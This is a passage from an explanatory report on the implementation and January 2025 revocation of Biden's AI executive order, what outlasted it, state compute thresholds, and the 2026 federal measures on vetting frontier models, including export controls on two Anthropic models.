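Agencies did not meet all 13 requirements on time. According to GAO, the General Services Administration had 90 days, until January 28, to issue a framework for approving AI cloud services faster, but issued the final version on June 27, five months late. This contradicts a report by FedScoop, a trade news site, that agencies had met the requirements "by the March 2024 deadline". It also contradicts the White House statement of January 29 that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions, unless the White House was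 counting a draft.

Stanford HAI last updated its tracker in June 2024, so its checks do not cover the many deadlines in July and October. Public evidence about those deadlines comes mostly from White House statements and the documents themselves.

### Was the order "vaporware"?

*Experts react*, by Brookie, Whitman and colleagues, collected early responses from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The harshest came from Steven Tiell, who called the order "the equivalent of vaporware", meaning software that sounds good, doesn't exist and probably never will. His prediction was wrong, since within a year there were testing guides, rules for agencies, a working research pilot and many reports. Tiell also said the order never mentioned notice or transparency, but section 10.1(b) lists notice among the minimum practices and section 8(a) refers to the transparency of AI models.

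Mark MacCarthy made a better version of the complaint in Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*. MacCarthy accepted that agencies would produce work, but expected most of it outside national security to be voluntary standards and best practices. MacCarthy called the new requirements compelling companies to act in the public interest "pretty slim pickings". This was largely right, since NIST's profile is advice and OMB's memorandum binds only the government. A high completion rate shows that agencies wrote what Biden had asked for, but not that anyone outside government changed what they did.

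Funding was the other early worry. Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* (2023) reported a week after the signing that it was unresolved, and Axios' *The latest AI executive order deadlines* (2024) warned in February that a government shutdown could disrupt the work. Only Congress can provide new money, so agencies had to work within their existing budgets. Those seem to have been enough for reports and guidance, which are fairly cheap, but the shortage may have mattered more for programs that needed people or equipment. By October 2024, the hiring drive had brought in just over 250 AI specialists across the federal government.

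## How the order was revoked and what outlasted it

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump signaled that he would scrap it, according to Fortune (2024), and in July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise in its election platform. R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* quotes the two-sentence passage. Republicans called the order "dangerous" and said they would repeal it because it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. They promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

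The platform doesn't cite any provision of the order, so readers have to guess which ideas the party meant. The most likely are the directives to agencies on discrimination in housing, criminal justice and public benefits. The reports that companies had to give the government covered security and dangerous abilities, not a model's politics.

### The revocation on January 20, 2025

Trump kept the promise on his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda from the Biden era. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

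In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programs, "orders to open the borders" and "climate extremism". AI appears in the document only in the title of the revoked order, with no explanation of why Trump revoked it.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not cancel everything agencies had produced under them. Section 3(b) told the directors of the White House's domestic policy and economic councils to review all actions taken under the 78 items and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". That review would have been pointless if the documents had lapsed automatically. An OMB memorandum normally stands until OMB withdraws it, and an agency must go through a formal process to repeal a final regulation. One such regulation applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs, and Defense One (2024) counted it among the results of Biden's order.

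Trump also left some of Biden's other AI work in place that day. A legal alert on Mondaq noted that the list of revoked orders did not include Biden's January 14, 2025 order on AI infrastructure. Trump revoked that order six months later, on July 23.

### Executive Order 14179 and the wrong date

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but many accounts credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. The mistake comes from a White House fact sheet issued the day he signed the second order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which stated that the new order "Revokes the Biden AI Executive Order".

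The official Federal Register text of *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has no clause that revokes Biden's order. Section 5, headed "Implementation of Order Revocation", refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Section 1 probably added to the confusion, because it states that the new order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" without naming any.

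In a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025, Trump confirmed that Biden's order "was revoked by Executive Order 14148 of January 20, 2025". He had to notify Congress because Biden's order had used emergency economic powers. A note in the US Code, the official compilation of federal laws, also records the revocation and cites section 2(ggg) of Trump's order, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack.

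Even so, Trump repeated the error in December 2025. In Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Executive Order 14179. An entry in the policy database of the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, contains three errors: it dates Executive Order 14179 to January 20, credits it with the revocation, and says it also revoked "all actions taken under" Biden's order. FedScoop correctly reported at the time that Trump wanted a review of work stemming from an order he had already rescinded.

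Executive Order 14179 made that review more specific by requiring three presidential advisers, responsible for science, AI and national security, to examine everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They had to identify anything that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions until they had done so. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two AI memoranda and the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

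### What became of the rules and documents

| Product of the order | Position on January 20, 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Company reporting rule | Proposed | Apparently never finalized |
| Cloud customer rule | Proposed | Apparently never finalized; part of its legal basis survived |
| OMB memoranda on using and buying AI | In force | OMB replaced both on April 3, 2025 |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Final but voluntary | Remained available as voluntary guidance |
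| DNA screening framework | Published, but not yet a condition of federal research grants | Trump ordered its revision or replacement on May 5, 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum | In force | Left standing, pending a review |

The company reports were the easiest to end, because the proposed rule had never taken effect and the continuing duty to report rested on Biden's instruction to Commerce. The Defense Production Act is still law, so Commerce could survey the industry again if a president wanted it to.

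More of the cloud rule's legal basis survived. The rule's identity checks came from the order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, and he left that order off the list of those he revoked. He also told Congress in the March letter that the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks "remains in effect". Only the duty to report foreign customers' training runs had depended on Biden's order, so Commerce could finish about half of the rule without a new order from the president.

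OMB issued its replacements, memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, ten days late. M-25-21 changed less than the rhetoric about Biden's order suggests. It merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact AI", but kept the Chief AI Officers and a set of minimum practices, including testing before use. Agencies still had to stop using any high-impact system that did not follow these practices.

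NIST's guidance was always voluntary, so revoking the order lifted no legal duty to follow it. But the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from the framework that the profile accompanies.

The DNA screening framework fared much like OMB's memoranda, at least in principle. In Executive Order 14292, Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace it, and the Action Plan then endorsed its central idea of tying federal research money to screening.

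The fate of the National Security Memorandum is the hardest to trace. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14148 gave the National Security Advisor until March 6, 2025, to review every such memorandum from Biden's term and recommend which to rescind, but the order did not itself revoke any of them.

The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up to help carry out the order, also survived under other names. Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cited the center's voluntary tests as a reason not to create a new regulator, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting models for testing before release since 2024. By November 2026, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White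 House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### The compute threshold in state law

The order's best-known number, 10^26 operations, also remains in use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's legislature used the same number in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, and also required that training cost more than $100 million. Later amendments brought New York's definitions closer to California's. Biden had meant the number as a stopgap until Commerce chose something better, but it is now in statutes, which are much harder to change.

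California's lawmakers did improve on it in one respect. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other major changes to a model, as well as the original training. Developers can change what a model can do after training with fairly little computing, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, and a threshold that counts only the original training would miss that work.

In Executive Order 14365, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The only law he singled out was Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. But Commerce also had to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which could include reporting laws like California's. The order did not repeal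 any state laws, because a president cannot do that by executive order.

### The turn in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

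*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners".

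Summaries often get that last point wrong. The law firm King & Spalding, for example, wrote that the access comes up to 30 days before public release. In the text, the period ends when the developer plans to give the model to selected partners, which may be before the public gets it.

Section 3(c) bars using the section to create a mandatory license or approval step. The White House also insisted on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, and said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

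Ten days after the signing, Commerce used a different law to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic said it could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

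The government was apparently worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

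Mayer Brown found no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreign person in the world on these grounds, and Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

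The administration finished its voluntary framework by August. An official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is not, but the White House has kept it from the public, wrote Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

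### How the 2026 measures compare with Biden's order

Biden's order was more coercive on paper because it made companies report under the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 14409 asks for cooperation and cites no specific statute, and an article in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have made it mandatory without one. In practice, though, the government interfered far more in 2026. Biden's order did not let officials pull a model from the market, but Lutnick's letter had that effect within hours.

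*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the letter also changed what "voluntary" means. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad release. The article describes Biden's rules for companies as "small in comparison". "Licensing" is a strong word for one withdrawn directive and one request, but a company that had just watched a competitor lose its two best models would think carefully before refusing a similar request.

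The timing also differs, since the government heard about training runs at the planning stage under Biden's order and may hear later under the 2026 framework. But the framework gives it more information, because officials can test the model itself instead of reading a company's account of its tests.

Biden's order was much more open. Anyone could read its definitions and threshold, and Commerce asked the public to comment on the proposed rule, though the companies' reports stayed confidential. A developer in 2026 has to ask the government whether its model counts. Some of this secrecy can reasonably be defended, since a public hacking test might help attackers or let developers train their models to the test. The reason for hiding the unclassified framework is less clear.

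### Was the repeal justified?

The administration's main argument was economic. In the January 23 fact sheet, the White House said Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. It also wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Supporters in the industry shared the concern about innovation. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote on X that most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster", according to The Washington Times (2025).

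Adam Thierer of R Street said the White House should not have tried to "make AI laws by executive decree".

Thierer's argument is stronger than the economic one, because Biden's order was in force for less than 15 months and Commerce never finalized its main rule for companies. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, he credited the industry's growth to cuts to "bureaucratic constraints", but developers had faced few such constraints.

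Critics of the repeal point out that the order required little of companies. A handful of large developers had to file reports, which would show the government who was building the most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. TIME reported before the election that the repeal pledge worried some AI experts because the order dealt with threats to civil rights, privacy and national security.

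The events of June 2026 gave the critics new arguments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* argued that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have no option but "one-off, private directives". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of that month, some in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation". Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the June order had the right structure but should have been mandatory.

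Keeping Biden's order might not have prevented the clash over Fable 5, however. Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, so officials already had much of the information a reporting rule would have given them. Neither they nor Biden's order had a public procedure for deciding what to do about a weakness found after release. Thierer's complaint about rule by decree applies at least as well to a private letter and a classified threshold as it did to Biden's order, which was public.
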